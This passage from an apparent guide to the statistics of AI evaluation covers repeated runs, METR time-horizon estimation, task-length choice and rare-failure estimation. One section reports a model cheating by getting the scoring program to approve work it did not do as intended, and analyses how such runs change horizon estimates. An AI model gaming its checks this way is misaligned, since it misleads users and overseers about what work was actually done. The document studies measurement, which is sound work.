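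At the best number of repeats, runs account for the same share of the variance as of the cost, which is one seventh in the example. *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025) derives a similar square-root rule for dividing money between cheap automatic scores and expensive trusted labels. In its example, the researchers had labelled 5% of the outputs, but the best share under the rule was about 17%.

Estimating B and W for the formula requires at least a few repeats. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* explains that with only one run per item, a system's special weakness on an item looks the same as an unlucky run. Two runs of an item disagree with probability 2p(1 − p), so W is half the share of items on which two runs disagree. If the average score is 50% and two runs disagree on 20% of items, W is 0.10 and B is 0.5 × 0.5 − 0.10 = 0.15.

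An evaluator could also reduce W by lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is. But this changes the behaviour under test, a point that *Agentic RAG Evaluation* (2026) credits to Miller. Lowering the temperature makes sense only if users will run the system at the same setting.

A few repeats can also show that a benchmark score is more precise than it seems. Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, aimed to estimate the average of five recorded runs on each of 880 programming problems. If all five runs of every problem agree, one run per problem gives the exact score, but an evaluator who has seen only one run of each problem cannot know that.

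They therefore ran each problem once, repeated 220 problems chosen at random, and used the number of disagreements between runs to calculate a confidence interval. For 15 of 16 model configurations, the intervals were narrower than those from 1,100 runs drawn evenly from the whole set, with a median reduction in width of 30.6%. On agent tasks with up to two attempts, the method's intervals were wider in 138 of 144 comparisons. Its intervals also describe only the chosen problems and runs, so they leave out the uncertainty about other problems.

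### How often repeated runs agree

METR's data show how redundant repeated runs can be. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, analysed repeated runs by 26 AI systems on 228 tasks. In 83% of the sets of repeated runs, the runs either all passed or all failed. About 60% would be expected if the runs were independent, with pass probabilities given by the fitted time-horizon curve.

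Repeated runs on a task can agree more often than the curve predicts, even if no run affects another. The curve gives a system the same pass probability on all tasks of the same length, but those tasks can differ in difficulty for other reasons. Suppose a system passes 80% of its runs on one-hour tasks and attempts each task four times. If its pass probability is 80% on every task, all four runs will have the same result on about 41% of tasks. If it always solves 80% of the tasks and never solves the rest, all four runs will have the same result on every task.

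The correlation between two runs of an item is ρ = B/(B + W), and r runs of one item are worth

r / (1 + (r − 1)ρ)

runs of separate items. With B = 0.15 and W = 0.10, ρ is 0.6, and five runs of one item are worth only about 1.5 items run once. An analysis that treats all runs as independent therefore calculates standard errors that are too small. It also gives too much weight to the tasks with the most runs. Nguyen and Fithian reduce that weight by including a correlation between runs in their model.

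### What only repeated runs can show

Some parameters, such as how an agent's hazard changes during a task, cannot be estimated without repeated runs. The hazard is the rate at which the agent fails at a given point, if it has not failed already. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, argues that a curve of success against task length cannot support the conclusion that the hazard declines during a task if the curve is based on single runs. Several analysts have drawn that conclusion because success falls more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would imply.

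Suppose that, at every length, half the tasks carry no risk of failure, and on the other half the agent has a constant hazard, with a 50% chance of failing in each hour. The overall success rate is 75% on one-hour tasks, 62.5% on two-hour tasks and 53% on four-hour tasks. A single constant hazard that matched the one-hour result would give 56% and 32% for the longer tasks. The overall rates therefore make the hazard appear to fall over time, even though it is constant in every task.

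Repeated runs can reveal the difference. If the agent attempts each one-hour task twice, the chance that both runs succeed is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25, or 62.5%. This equals the single-run success rate on two-hour tasks because, with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run. If the hazard rose during a task, the second hour would be riskier than the first, so the chance that both one-hour runs succeed would equal the success rate of one run on a task shorter than two hours. If the hazard fell, it would equal the success rate on a task longer than two hours.

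Zhao makes this precise with a model in which the success probability on a task of length t is

exp(−Z tᵏ)

Z measures how hard the task is for the agent. The hazard rises during a task if k is above 1 and falls if k is below 1. The chance that two runs both succeed is exp(−2Z tᵏ), which equals the chance that one run succeeds on a task 2^(1/k) times as long. The factor 2^(1/k) is 2 for k = 1, about 1.4 for k = 2, and 4 for k = 0.5. It doesn't depend on Z, so it also holds for a mixture of easy and hard tasks. The evaluator can estimate k by comparing the success curve for one run with the curve for two runs both succeeding.

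No model in the main analyses of METR's public data had a 95% interval for k entirely below 1, so these analyses gave no evidence of a falling hazard. For the five most capable models in the first data release, the intervals all indicated a rising hazard. In the later release, the result depended on where the task lengths came from. When Zhao used only tasks that people had been timed on, none of the ten leading models showed a clear rise in hazard.

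These results depend on several assumptions. Runs must be independent once the task is fixed. A shared server fault, for example, would make runs agree too often and make the hazard appear to rise, so Zhao also compared runs started in different batches. The mix of difficulties must not change with task length, and a long task must behave like a short one that continues for longer. METR's data can't be used to test this last assumption because they don't include the same task at several lengths, so a value of k above 1 might mean that tasks get harder for agents faster than they get longer for people. To test this, an evaluator would need to run the same task several times at each of several lengths.

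Repeats are also necessary to estimate consistency, such as the chance that a system succeeds on all of 60 attempts at a task. Raising the observed pass rate to the power of 60 can give a badly wrong estimate when there are few runs. For example, a system with a 90% chance of passing each run has a 59% chance of passing five out of five. The estimate would then be 100%, although the true chance of 60 successes is about 0.2%.

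Tironi and colleagues avoid this by fitting one distribution to the pass probabilities of all the tasks. They use a mixture of one to four beta distributions, which are flexible curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. For a single beta distribution, the chance that k runs of a random task all pass is

α/(α + β) × (α + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (α + k − 1)/(α + β + k − 1)

If the average score is 50%, with a variance of B = 0.15 between tasks and W = 0.10 between runs of the same task, a beta distribution of pass probabilities has α = β = 1/3. Under that distribution, the system has a 23% chance of passing a randomly chosen task ten times in a row, compared with 0.1% if its pass probability were 50% on every task.

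Tironi and colleagues used five runs per task to estimate the chance of 60 successes and an average of the chances of at least one success in up to 60 attempts. They measured the error against estimates from 80 runs. On 3,600 science questions, the average error was 13.7 percentage points with the obvious method and 1.4 with theirs. On two collections of competition mathematics, with at most 53 tasks per fit, it fell from 12.9 to 4.8 and from 14.8 to 6.6.

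The improvement on mathematics may be smaller because there were few tasks. The method also depends on the shape of the fitted curve near 1. It is hard to tell from five passes whether the pass probability is 95% or 99.9%, but the chance of 60 successes in a row is 5% in the first case and 94% in the second. Tironi and colleagues recommend direct estimates when each task has at least as many runs as the number of attempts in the target.

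### Varying the conditions

A score also depends on the test conditions. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Data* points out that on agent benchmarks, the estimated ability partly reflects the scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and act in several steps. To learn how a system performs under a range of conditions, an evaluator can treat each condition as a factor and vary it deliberately.

A factorial design tests every combination of conditions. Two prompts, two scaffolds and two token budgets make eight combinations. The pass rates below are invented for illustration.

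| Prompt | Scaffold | Small token budget | Large token budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Basic | 40% | 44% |
| Plain | Advanced | 42% | 66% |
| Detailed | Basic | 44% | 48% |
| Detailed | Advanced | 46% | 70% |

The detailed prompt always adds four points. The larger token budget adds four points with the basic scaffold but 24 with the advanced one, perhaps because only the advanced scaffold lets the agent use the extra tokens to check its work. An evaluator who started from the 40% combination and changed one factor at a time would find gains of four points from the prompt, two from the scaffold and four from the token budget. Adding these gains to 40% would give an estimate of 50% for the best combination, which is 20 points too low.

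The factorial design also gives more precise comparisons from the same number of runs. With 400 runs, it compares 200 runs with the other 200 for each factor. Changing one factor at a time splits the 400 runs into four conditions of 100, so each comparison is between two sets of 100 runs and has twice the variance.

If these eight combinations are equally common in use, the average pass rate is 50%. An evaluator who picks one combination at random and runs 100 items estimates that average with a standard error of about 12 points. Running 10,000 items reduces the error only to about 11 points, because it comes mostly from the choice of combination. Spreading the original 100 runs evenly over all eight combinations reduces the error to about 5 points.

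When the aim is to compare models, a condition that helps them all equally does no harm. The problem is a condition that favours some models. Stanford AIMS Lab measures this with the generalizability coefficient, the share of the variance in models' average scores that reflects stable differences between them. With n items in each of c conditions, it is

G = M / (M + I/n + C/c + E/(nc))

M is the variance between models' true averages, I is the variance from models doing unusually well or badly on particular items, C is the same for conditions, and E is the remaining variance. Suppose M = 0.01, I = 0.05, C = 0.005 and E = 0.15. With 100 items in one condition, G is 0.59. Increasing the number of items to 1,000 raises G to 0.66. Running the original 100 items in five conditions instead raises it to 0.85 and takes half as many runs as the 1,000 items.

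*Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied this kind of analysis to six models, four scaffolds and four safety benchmarks. The largest source of variance, about 59% of the total, was that different models did well on different benchmarks. Even with eight scaffolds and 12 benchmarks, the projected G was 0.51, so about half the variance in average scores would not reflect stable differences between models. But six models are too few for a precise estimate. Three other versions of the analysis gave values from 0 to 0.58, and all their intervals included zero.

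The evaluator can find out which factors matter before the full test. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026) recommends running a small pilot study that varies the factors likely to change in use, then calculating the variance under different ways of dividing the budget. It warns against following the result mechanically, because the result depends on which prompts and judges are in the pilot.

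The beta-mixture method can estimate how much scores vary across a large set of prompt wordings. Tironi and colleagues treated each wording as a task. With 300 results on MMLU, their estimated distribution of scores was off by 3.7 points on average, compared with 8.5 for an IRT method that also used only the results. The method does not account for some questions being harder than others, so it works best when every wording gets a similar mix of questions.

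### Choosing which models to run

When the target is a trend across models, each model is one observation, so the evaluator must choose which models to test. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) studied how high a benchmark score developers can reach with a given amount of training compute. For each of six benchmarks, they estimated a boundary that 98% of models should not exceed. The boundary is an S-shaped function of the logarithm of compute.

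They assumed that the cost of testing a model is proportional to its number of parameters, and chose models as follows:

1. Make an initial estimate of the curve.
2. Divide the range of compute into bins, and calculate how uncertain the boundary would be at the middle of each bin for a given set of models.
3. Score the set by its average variance across the bins, where lower is better, and add a bonus for spreading the models across bins.
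4. Keep adding the model that improves the score most per unit of cost, until the budget runs out.

The average variance is the I-optimality criterion, and the bonus is proportional to the sum of the logarithms of the number of models in each bin. A second model in a bin adds 0.69 to this sum, while an eleventh adds only 0.10, so the bonus favors spreading models across bins. Spreading them also helps protect against errors in the initial estimate of the curve, since the calculated variances depend on that estimate.

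To test the design, the researchers fitted boundaries to models from one period and checked them on models from the next. Spending about 20% of the cost of testing every model gave boundaries close to those fitted to all the models, and 5% was enough on the GPQA and MUSR benchmarks. Small models cost less to test, so 20% of the cost may cover far more than 20% of the models. These results compare the design with testing every model, so they don't show how much better it is than choosing models at random for the same cost.

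The age of the models matters too. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of models below the previous period's boundary was within two percentage points of the intended 98%. On difficult mathematics problems, newer models exceeded the old boundary more often than intended. An evaluator who tracks progress on such a benchmark has to keep testing recent models, even if older ones already cover the whole range of compute.

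## Choosing task lengths to estimate a time horizon

An evaluator who wants to estimate a time horizon chooses test items by how long they take people. METR's procedure, which *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* introduced, has five steps:

1. Time people on each task. Skilled professionals attempt it, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Times of one hour and four hours, for example, give a length of two hours.
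2. Have the AI system attempt each task several times, usually six to eight.
3. Score each run as a pass or a fail. If a task has a graded score, the pass mark represents human performance.
4. Fit a logistic curve to the results, with the logarithm of task length as the difficulty.
5. Find the lengths at which the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve is

P = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the length of the task, h is the 50% horizon and β is the slope. This is the two-parameter curve again, with ln h as the ability, ln t as the difficulty and β as the discrimination. METR does not have to calibrate the tasks on earlier models, because the human times supply the difficulties. The 80% horizon is h / 4^(1/β), so it depends on the slope as well as on the 50% horizon.

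In the original study, 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A ratio of five means each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success, ln(P/(1 − P)), by about 0.6. The calculations below use this slope.

Many tasks belong to families of similar tasks. METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. To get an interval, it redraws families, tasks and runs at random, refits the curve each time, and reports the range that contains 95% of the results.

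### Which lengths constrain which estimate

For a system with a 50% horizon of 16 hours, the best task lengths depend on the quantity that the evaluator wants to estimate.

| Quantity | Best pass rates | Best task lengths |
|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 50% | 16 hours |
| 80% horizon | 80% | 3.2 hours |
| Slope | 92% and 8% | 1 hour and 256 hours |

If the guess behind a single-length plan is wrong, the evaluator needs the slope to correct it but cannot estimate the slope from runs at one length. A real suite therefore has to cover a range of task lengths.

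Time Horizon 1.1, the suite that METR introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in 79 families. Sixty-six of the tasks are single steps that take a person at most 30 seconds, such as picking out the shell script from four file names. Another 31 take eight hours or more, such as making a program for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. Only five tasks take 16 hours or more, and none takes longer than 30 hours.

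The table shows some of METR's estimates with this suite. The first four are from METR (2026), the January announcement. In March, METR corrected an error that had made the fitted curves too shallow. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%.

| System | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 1 hour | 0.5 to 1.8 hours |
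| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2 to 8 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | at least 16 hours | 8.5 to 55 hours |

The upper end of the Mythos interval is nearly twice the length of the longest task, so it depends on the assumed shape of the curve. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite. "At least 16 hours" means only that the estimate fell where the suite has too few tasks to measure a horizon. It is not a lower confidence limit, since the interval extends down to 8.5 hours.

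The January update gives some idea of how much long tasks help. The previous suite had 170 tasks, 14 of which took eight hours or more, and gave an interval of 1.8 to 21 hours for Claude Opus 4.5. The new interval is 40% narrower on a logarithmic scale. Adding the same number of tasks with the old mix of lengths would have narrowed it by only about 14%. The long tasks may not account for all of the difference, because METR also corrected some tasks and changed its testing software.

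With so few long tasks, a handful of them can move an estimate by hours. In a March research note, METR (2026) recalculated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon without the 34 public tasks, and the estimate fell from 12 hours to about seven. Most of the change came from RE-Bench, a set of five eight-hour machine-learning tasks. Opus 4.6 did far better than Opus 4.5 on four of them. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and the model seems to be especially good at tasks that require optimising a measurable result. New long tasks should therefore vary in kind as well as in length.

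### Adding tasks below, near and above the horizon

Suppose an evaluator suspects a horizon of 16 hours and already has 40 one-hour tasks, 26 eight-hour tasks and five 16-hour tasks. For simplicity, each task counts as one independent result, since repeated runs of a task mostly agree. The information matrix for two unknowns gives the approximate uncertainty after the evaluator adds 20 tasks of a single length. A factor of 3 means the 95% interval runs from a third of the estimate to three times it.

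| 20 added tasks | Pass rate on them | Factor for 50% horizon | Factor for 80% horizon | Standard error of slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 3.0 | 2.1 | 0.21 |
| 1 hour | 92% | 3.0 | 2.0 | 0.19 |
| 4 hours | 77% | 2.9 | 1.9 | 0.21 |
| 16 hours | 50% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.17 |
| 64 hours | 23% | 1.9 | 2.1 | 0.13 |
| 256 hours | 8% | 2.1 | 2.1 | 0.12 |

Tasks well below the horizon hardly improve the estimate of the 50% horizon. Even an unlimited number of four-hour tasks would reduce the factor only to about 2.6, because the evaluator would still have to extrapolate the curve from four hours to 16 using an uncertain slope.

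Tasks of 64 hours do slightly better than tasks at the suspected horizon, although the system would fail most of them. The suite already has many tasks on the easy side of the curve, so hard ones do more to narrow the estimate of the slope. They also hedge against underestimating the system, because they would match its true horizon exactly if that were 64 hours.

For the 80% horizon, by contrast, the four-hour tasks help most and the longest tasks hardly help. An evaluator who cares about reliable performance can therefore use much shorter tasks.

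The evaluator can also narrow the interval by estimating the slope from other systems. If the evaluator knew the slope, the original 71 tasks would give a factor of 2.0 for the 50% horizon, about the same as adding 20 long tasks. METR found that fitting a single slope to all systems predicted results on held-out task families better than its usual method, which fits a separate slope to each system.

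Very short tasks can make the estimate worse. With a 12-hour horizon, the curve gives a failure rate of about one in 300 on one-minute tasks. Real systems sometimes fail easy tasks more often than that, and these failures flatten the whole fitted curve. METR showed this by altering Opus 4.6's results so that it passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to nine, even though the altered results were strictly better. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to over two hours.

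METR also tried other curves, including one with a ceiling of 99.5% to allow for occasional failures on easy tasks. Across the reasonable alternatives, the 50% horizon for Opus 4.6 varied by a factor of about 1.5, and the 80% horizon by a factor of two. The variation was generally smaller for weaker systems, which have more tasks on both sides of their horizons.

### Errors in the human times

These calculations treat the length of each task as exact, but 29% of the tasks have an expert's estimate instead of valid human times. The problem is worst among the longest tasks. In the January suite, METR had measured human times for only five of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

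METR estimates that 80% of individual human times are within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates are within a factor of four. Averaging several human times reduces the error. Under METR's error model, 80% of averages over four successful attempts are within a factor of about 1.6 of the true length.

Errors of this size tend to make the longest tasks look longer than they are, because a task is more likely to rank among the longest if someone overestimated it. Suppose the true lengths of a group of tasks centre on four hours and vary about as much as the experts' errors. If an expert estimates that a task takes 20 hours, the best guess for its true length is only about nine hours. Overestimating task lengths leads to overestimating the horizons of the strongest systems.

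METR used two methods to check how much this matters. The first capped all task lengths at eight hours, which lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by 10% to 15%. The second, SIMEX, adds more random error to the lengths, measures how the horizon changes, and extrapolates back to lengths without error. The estimated reduction with SIMEX was about 30% for the strongest models, but METR could not rule out anything from no reduction to 60%.

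Failed human attempts may bias the estimates the other way. In the original study, people succeeded in 286 of 558 recorded attempts on the longer tasks, and METR averages the times from only the successful ones. If the people who failed would have needed more time than those who succeeded, the recorded lengths are too short. *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that accounting for failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%.

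In the same reanalysis, including random errors in the human times widened the intervals for horizons by only 14%. But if all the human times were off in the same direction by as much as people typically differ from one another, the horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. Adding more tasks would not correct this if METR timed them with the same kind of people. The horizon's doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An evaluator can therefore use cruder human times to estimate the trend than to determine whether a particular system's horizon exceeds eight hours.

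### When longer tasks are not harder

METR's curve assumes that every doubling of length adds the same amount of difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the relationship instead. The simpler of their two models is

ln(P/(1 − P)) = α − β f(log₂ t)

Here α is the ability of one system, while β and the function f are the same for every system. The function is a spline, a smooth curve made of joined pieces, constrained never to fall as tasks get longer.

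They found that difficulty barely changes across tasks that take humans between two and 30 minutes, and rises almost linearly outside that range. A system therefore needs a much smaller gain in ability to extend its time horizon from three minutes to 30 minutes than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases.

To test the curve, they divided the task families into five groups and predicted the results on each group from a fit to the other four. The shared flexible curve predicted better than a straight line with a shared slope on all 12 of their error measures. Most of the improvement came from systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, many of them from the GPT-4 era. The two kinds of curve are nearly the same for the strongest systems, so using the flexible one barely changes the estimates for recent models.

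An evaluator should place tasks differently when success falls only slowly with task length. Tasks of two, ten and 30 minutes then have almost the same difficulty, even though they are well spread in time, so they give little information about the slope and locate the horizon poorly. With 100 independent tasks that a system passes half the time, the standard error of its ability is about 0.2 in log-odds. If each doubling of length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, this error is a third of a doubling, or a factor of 1.26 in the horizon. If each doubling lowers them by only 0.1, the error is two doublings, or a factor of four.

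An evaluator can deal with this by spacing tasks according to their estimated difficulty and using the human times only to convert the result into hours. In the flat region, it may be better to report the estimated ability instead of hours. Nguyen and Fithian found that their ability estimates, after rescaling, were almost identical to the horizons METR had published.

### Beyond the longest task

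A good fit to existing tasks is weak evidence of how a system will perform on longer ones. Suppose a system passes 60% of 30-hour tasks and the suite contains nothing longer. If each further doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success by 0.6, as before, the 50% horizon is 48 hours. If the log-odds fall twice as fast beyond 30 hours, the horizon is 38 hours, and if they fall a third as fast, it is 122 hours. All three curves fit the existing results equally well.

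Holding out some task families does not help to choose between curve shapes, because the held-out tasks cover the same range of lengths. Nguyen and Fithian see no reason in advance to expect new, longer tasks to continue the nearly straight line. The earlier figures for 64-hour and 256-hour tasks also assume that the line continues, so they are good enough for planning but do not guarantee the calculated precision. Ideally, the evaluator would add tasks at two or more new lengths to check the curve's shape, even if tasks at a single length would give a narrower calculated interval.

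The evaluator can't create long tasks by joining short ones. METR counts 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as one-hour tasks rather than a single 1,000-hour task, because many people could solve them in parallel. A long task in METR's sense has later steps that depend on earlier ones, such as debugging a complex system where each fix exposes a new problem.

New tasks can also change what the suite measures. When METR moved from 170 tasks to 228, its time horizon estimate rose by 55% for GPT-5 and fell by 57% for a version of GPT-4. The estimated doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Some of this is noise, but METR thinks the new tasks probably came from a slightly different distribution of difficulty.

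METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), presents evaluations of skills that matter for AI research. According to Newsroom America, the update also added more open-ended tasks. In one, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the evaluations useful. If the longest tasks in a suite also require the most judgement, a drop in the pass rate may come from either the length or the judgement. To separate the two, the evaluator would need some short tasks that require judgement and some long tasks whose results a program can check.

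### Scoring runs in which the system cheats

For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the scoring rule affected the estimated time horizon more than the choice of task lengths plausibly could. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it treated runs in which the model cheated by getting the scoring program to approve its work without doing the task as intended.

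A small example shows the effect. Suppose a system makes 20 runs on 16-hour tasks. It passes eight honestly, passes six by cheating, and fails six. With the earlier slope of 0.6, the three obvious rules for scoring the cheating runs give very different horizons.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Pass rate | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 40% | 10 hours |
| Leave out | 57% | 22 hours |
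| Count as passes | 70% | 43 hours |

Running more tasks would not make these estimates agree. In the earlier example, adding 20 well-placed tasks narrowed the interval from a factor of 3.0 to 1.9, but the highest estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was more than 23 times the lowest. The two higher estimates are also far beyond the length of the longest task, where the shape of the curve is a guess.

How to score runs in which the system cheats depends on what the evaluator wants to know. Counting them as failures suits an evaluator who wants to know how much work a user can rely on the system to do properly. Leaving them out assumes that, without cheating, the system would have passed those tasks about as often as other tasks of the same length, which is doubtful if it cheats mainly when it is stuck. Counting them as passes measures how often the system can satisfy the scoring program, with or without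 cheating.

METR flags suspicious runs using language models, keyword searches and manual checks, and several people review the flagged runs before the scores are final. An evaluator with limited time for review should start with the longest tasks, because there are so few that one wrongly scored task can move the estimated horizon by hours.

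## Estimating the probability of rare failures

Evaluators can estimate a system's time horizon using tasks that it passes about half the time. They have no equivalent tasks for a failure that happens once in a million runs. Nearly every run ends without the failure, so each run provides almost no information about how likely the failure is.

### Counting failures

If a system fails with probability p on each run, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, or about exp(−np). This drops to 5% when np is about 3. An evaluator who sees no failures therefore has a 95% upper bound on p of about

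3/n

If a model shows no failures in 2,000 independent runs, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 0.15%. This bound can be too loose to show whether one model fails less often than another. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz, 2026) tests the language model Qwen3-8B and a version fine-tuned to write code that compares secret strings safely. Two thousand runs of each model typically showed no failures, which left it unclear whether the training had helped. Telling the two failure rates apart took a few hundred thousand runs in total.

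Estimating a failure rate takes more runs than bounding it. The relative standard error of a direct count is about 1/√(np), where np is the expected number of failures in n runs. An error of 10% therefore requires about 100 failures. That takes 100 million runs if the rate is one in a million, and if it is one in a billion, 100 billion, the figure that Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) give in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*.

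Small probabilities matter because they add up over many uses. The chance of at least one failure in m independent uses is

1 − (1 − p)ᵐ ≈ 1 − exp(−mp)

If a failure has a one-in-a-million chance of occurring on each use, the probability of seeing it at least once is 0.1% in 1,000 independent uses and 63% in a million. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a report that ChatGPT receives over 2.5 billion messages a day. At that volume, a failure with a probability of one in a million per message would happen about 2,500 times a day.

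By these formulas, if a system passes n test runs without failing and people then use it n times, they should expect three failures at the upper bound on its failure rate, which means a 95% chance of at least one. To reduce that chance to 5%, the evaluator would need about 58 failure-free test runs for every later use.

All this assumes that the runs are independent. Suppose that a server fault occurs on one day in 1,000 and makes the system fail once in 1,000 uses that day, and that the system never fails otherwise. The average failure rate is still one in a million, so with a million uses a day, the expected number of failures is still one a day. But the chance of any failure on a given day is 0.1% instead of 63%, and a day with the fault has about 1,000 failures. An evaluator who ran ten million tests on one day would probably see no failures and calculate an upper bound of 0.3 in a million,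 which is below the true rate.

### One input or many

For a single input x, the failure probability p(x) is the probability that the model's output fails. For a distribution of inputs, the failure probability is the average of p(x) over that distribution. Evaluators need this average to estimate the failure rate in deployment.

Systems with the same average failure probability can fail in very different ways. The average is one in a million if every input fails once in a million runs, and also if one input in a million always fails. In the first case the evaluator can study the outputs of any input, but in the second they must first find an input that fails, because rerunning the others reveals no failures.

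In early work on language models, only the inputs were random. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, used three small models that always output their top-ranked next token (a word or piece of a word). They drew random inputs from eight distributions and estimated how often a model would output a particular token. For each model and distribution, they chose 256 target tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000.

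Each estimation method was limited to 2¹⁶ (about 65,500) model calls, too few for an ordinary sample to contain most of these events even once. The reference values came from 2³² (about 4.3 billion) inputs. Even with that many inputs, the values for the rarest tokens are imprecise, since an event with a probability of one in a billion would appear only about four times.

Wu and Hilton compared two approaches to estimating the probability of a rare event. Importance sampling draws inputs that make the event more common, then corrects the estimate for that change. Activation extrapolation fits a distribution to the model's internal values and calculates how often values from that distribution would produce the event. One version of activation extrapolation splits each of n recorded internal states into two uncorrelated parts and recombines the parts into n² artificial states. This assumes that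 the parts are independent.

Both approaches beat ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did best. Wu and Hilton still saw value in extrapolation because it can estimate a failure's probability without finding an example of the failure. For example, if a model outputs a cryptographic hash of its input, it is infeasible to find an input that gives a chosen output, but estimating that output's probability is easy if one treats the hash as random.

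### Importance sampling

Let p(y) be the probability that the system produces output y, and let Φ(y) be 1 if the output is a failure and 0 if it is not. The failure probability μ is the sum of p(y)Φ(y) over all outputs. Multiplying and dividing by the probability q(y) under some other sampler changes nothing:

μ = Σ p(y) Φ(y) = Σ q(y) × (p(y)/q(y)) × Φ(y)

The sum on the right is an average over outputs from the other sampler. The evaluator can therefore draw N outputs from q and calculate

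estimate = (1/N) Σ Φ(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/q(yᵢ)

This is inverse-probability weighting again, with outputs in place of benchmark items. The estimate is unbiased if q gives nonzero probability to every failing output the system can produce. The evaluator must also be able to calculate p(y) and q(y), which for a language model requires the probability of every token in the output.

Suppose a system's failures take two forms. Form A has a probability of one in a million and form B nine in a million, so μ is ten in a million. The table shows two possible samplers.

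| | Form A | Form B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability under the system | 0.000001 | 0.000009 |
| Probability under a balanced sampler | 5% | 45% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.00002 | 0.00002 |
| Probability under a lopsided sampler | 50% | 0.01% |
| Weight of each failure | 0.000002 | 0.09 |

With the balanced sampler, half the runs fail and each failure counts for 0.00002, so the estimate averages 0.00001, the true failure probability. With 100 runs, the estimate has a relative error of 10%. Direct sampling would need ten million runs to reach the same relative error.

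The lopsided sampler also makes half the runs fail, but almost all of those failures are of form A. In 1,000 runs, there is a 90% chance that form B never appears. The estimate is then about one in a million, a tenth of the true value, and the usual 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 1.06 in a million. If form B appears once, which happens 9% of the time, the estimate jumps to about 91 in a million. The estimate is unbiased because these errors average out over many repeated samples, but a single sample of 1,000 runs almost never comes close to the true value. If the sampler could not produce form B, the estimate would stay near one in a million however many runs the evaluator made.

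Yang and colleagues give a formula that separates the two sources of error. If a share r of the sampler's runs fail, then

(relative standard error)² = (1 − r + χ²) / (rN)

Here χ² measures how far the sampler's mix of failures differs from the system's own mix. It equals the sum over all forms of (share of the system's failures)² / (share of the sampler's failures), minus 1. It is zero for the balanced sampler and about 4,050 for the lopsided one. The lopsided sampler's true relative error with 1,000 runs is therefore about 285%, though the error estimated from those runs is usually 3%.

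The evaluator cannot detect that form B is missing by checking whether a few large weights dominate the sample, because the sampled failures then all have the same weight. Mixing in some draws from the original system limits the error when sampling benchmark items, but it hardly helps here because the original system almost never produces form B.

Reichherzer and colleagues measured such a miss in a programming task where direct sampling found 21 failures, a rate of 0.012%. The importance-sampling estimate was 0.013 times that rate (95% interval 0.008 to 0.02 times). The altered sampler produced none of the failing programs found by direct sampling. On another task, the estimate was 11 times too high. They attribute overestimates like this to a rare failure that appears once and accounts for the whole estimate.

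### Using an altered model as the sampler

Yang and colleagues use an altered copy of the language model as the sampler. They adjust the copy to make the event more common, with a penalty for moving away from the original model's probabilities. The penalty grows when the importance weights become too uneven. They then draw a fresh set of outputs and apply the importance-sampling formula. The method assumes that the altered model still reaches the event in roughly the same mix of ways as the original.

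They tested it on 319 events with two small models, GPT-2 Small and a version of Gemma-2. Most of the events were harmless, such as the appearance of a particular token in the output. They chose token events because an ordinary run gives the token's probability at every step, even if the token never appears. Adding up those probabilities until the token first appears gives an unbiased estimate of the chance that it appears at all. The reference values for the rarest single-token events had standard errors of about 1% with this method.

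The table shows how many runs each method needed on GPT-2 Small for 95% of its estimates to be within a factor of ten of the true value. The saving in computation accounts for training the altered model. The first row averages ten events, and each of the other rows shows one event.

| Event | Probability per million | Direct runs | Runs of altered model | Saving in computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
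| One token, in 50 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 92 million | 1,103 | 949 times |
| Three tokens in order, in 10 | 1.25 | 2.4 million | 1,152 | 35 times |
| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | 3.7 | 805,000 | 4,096 | 11 times |
| Three tokens in any order, in 10 | 81 | 37,000 | 640 | 0.6 times |

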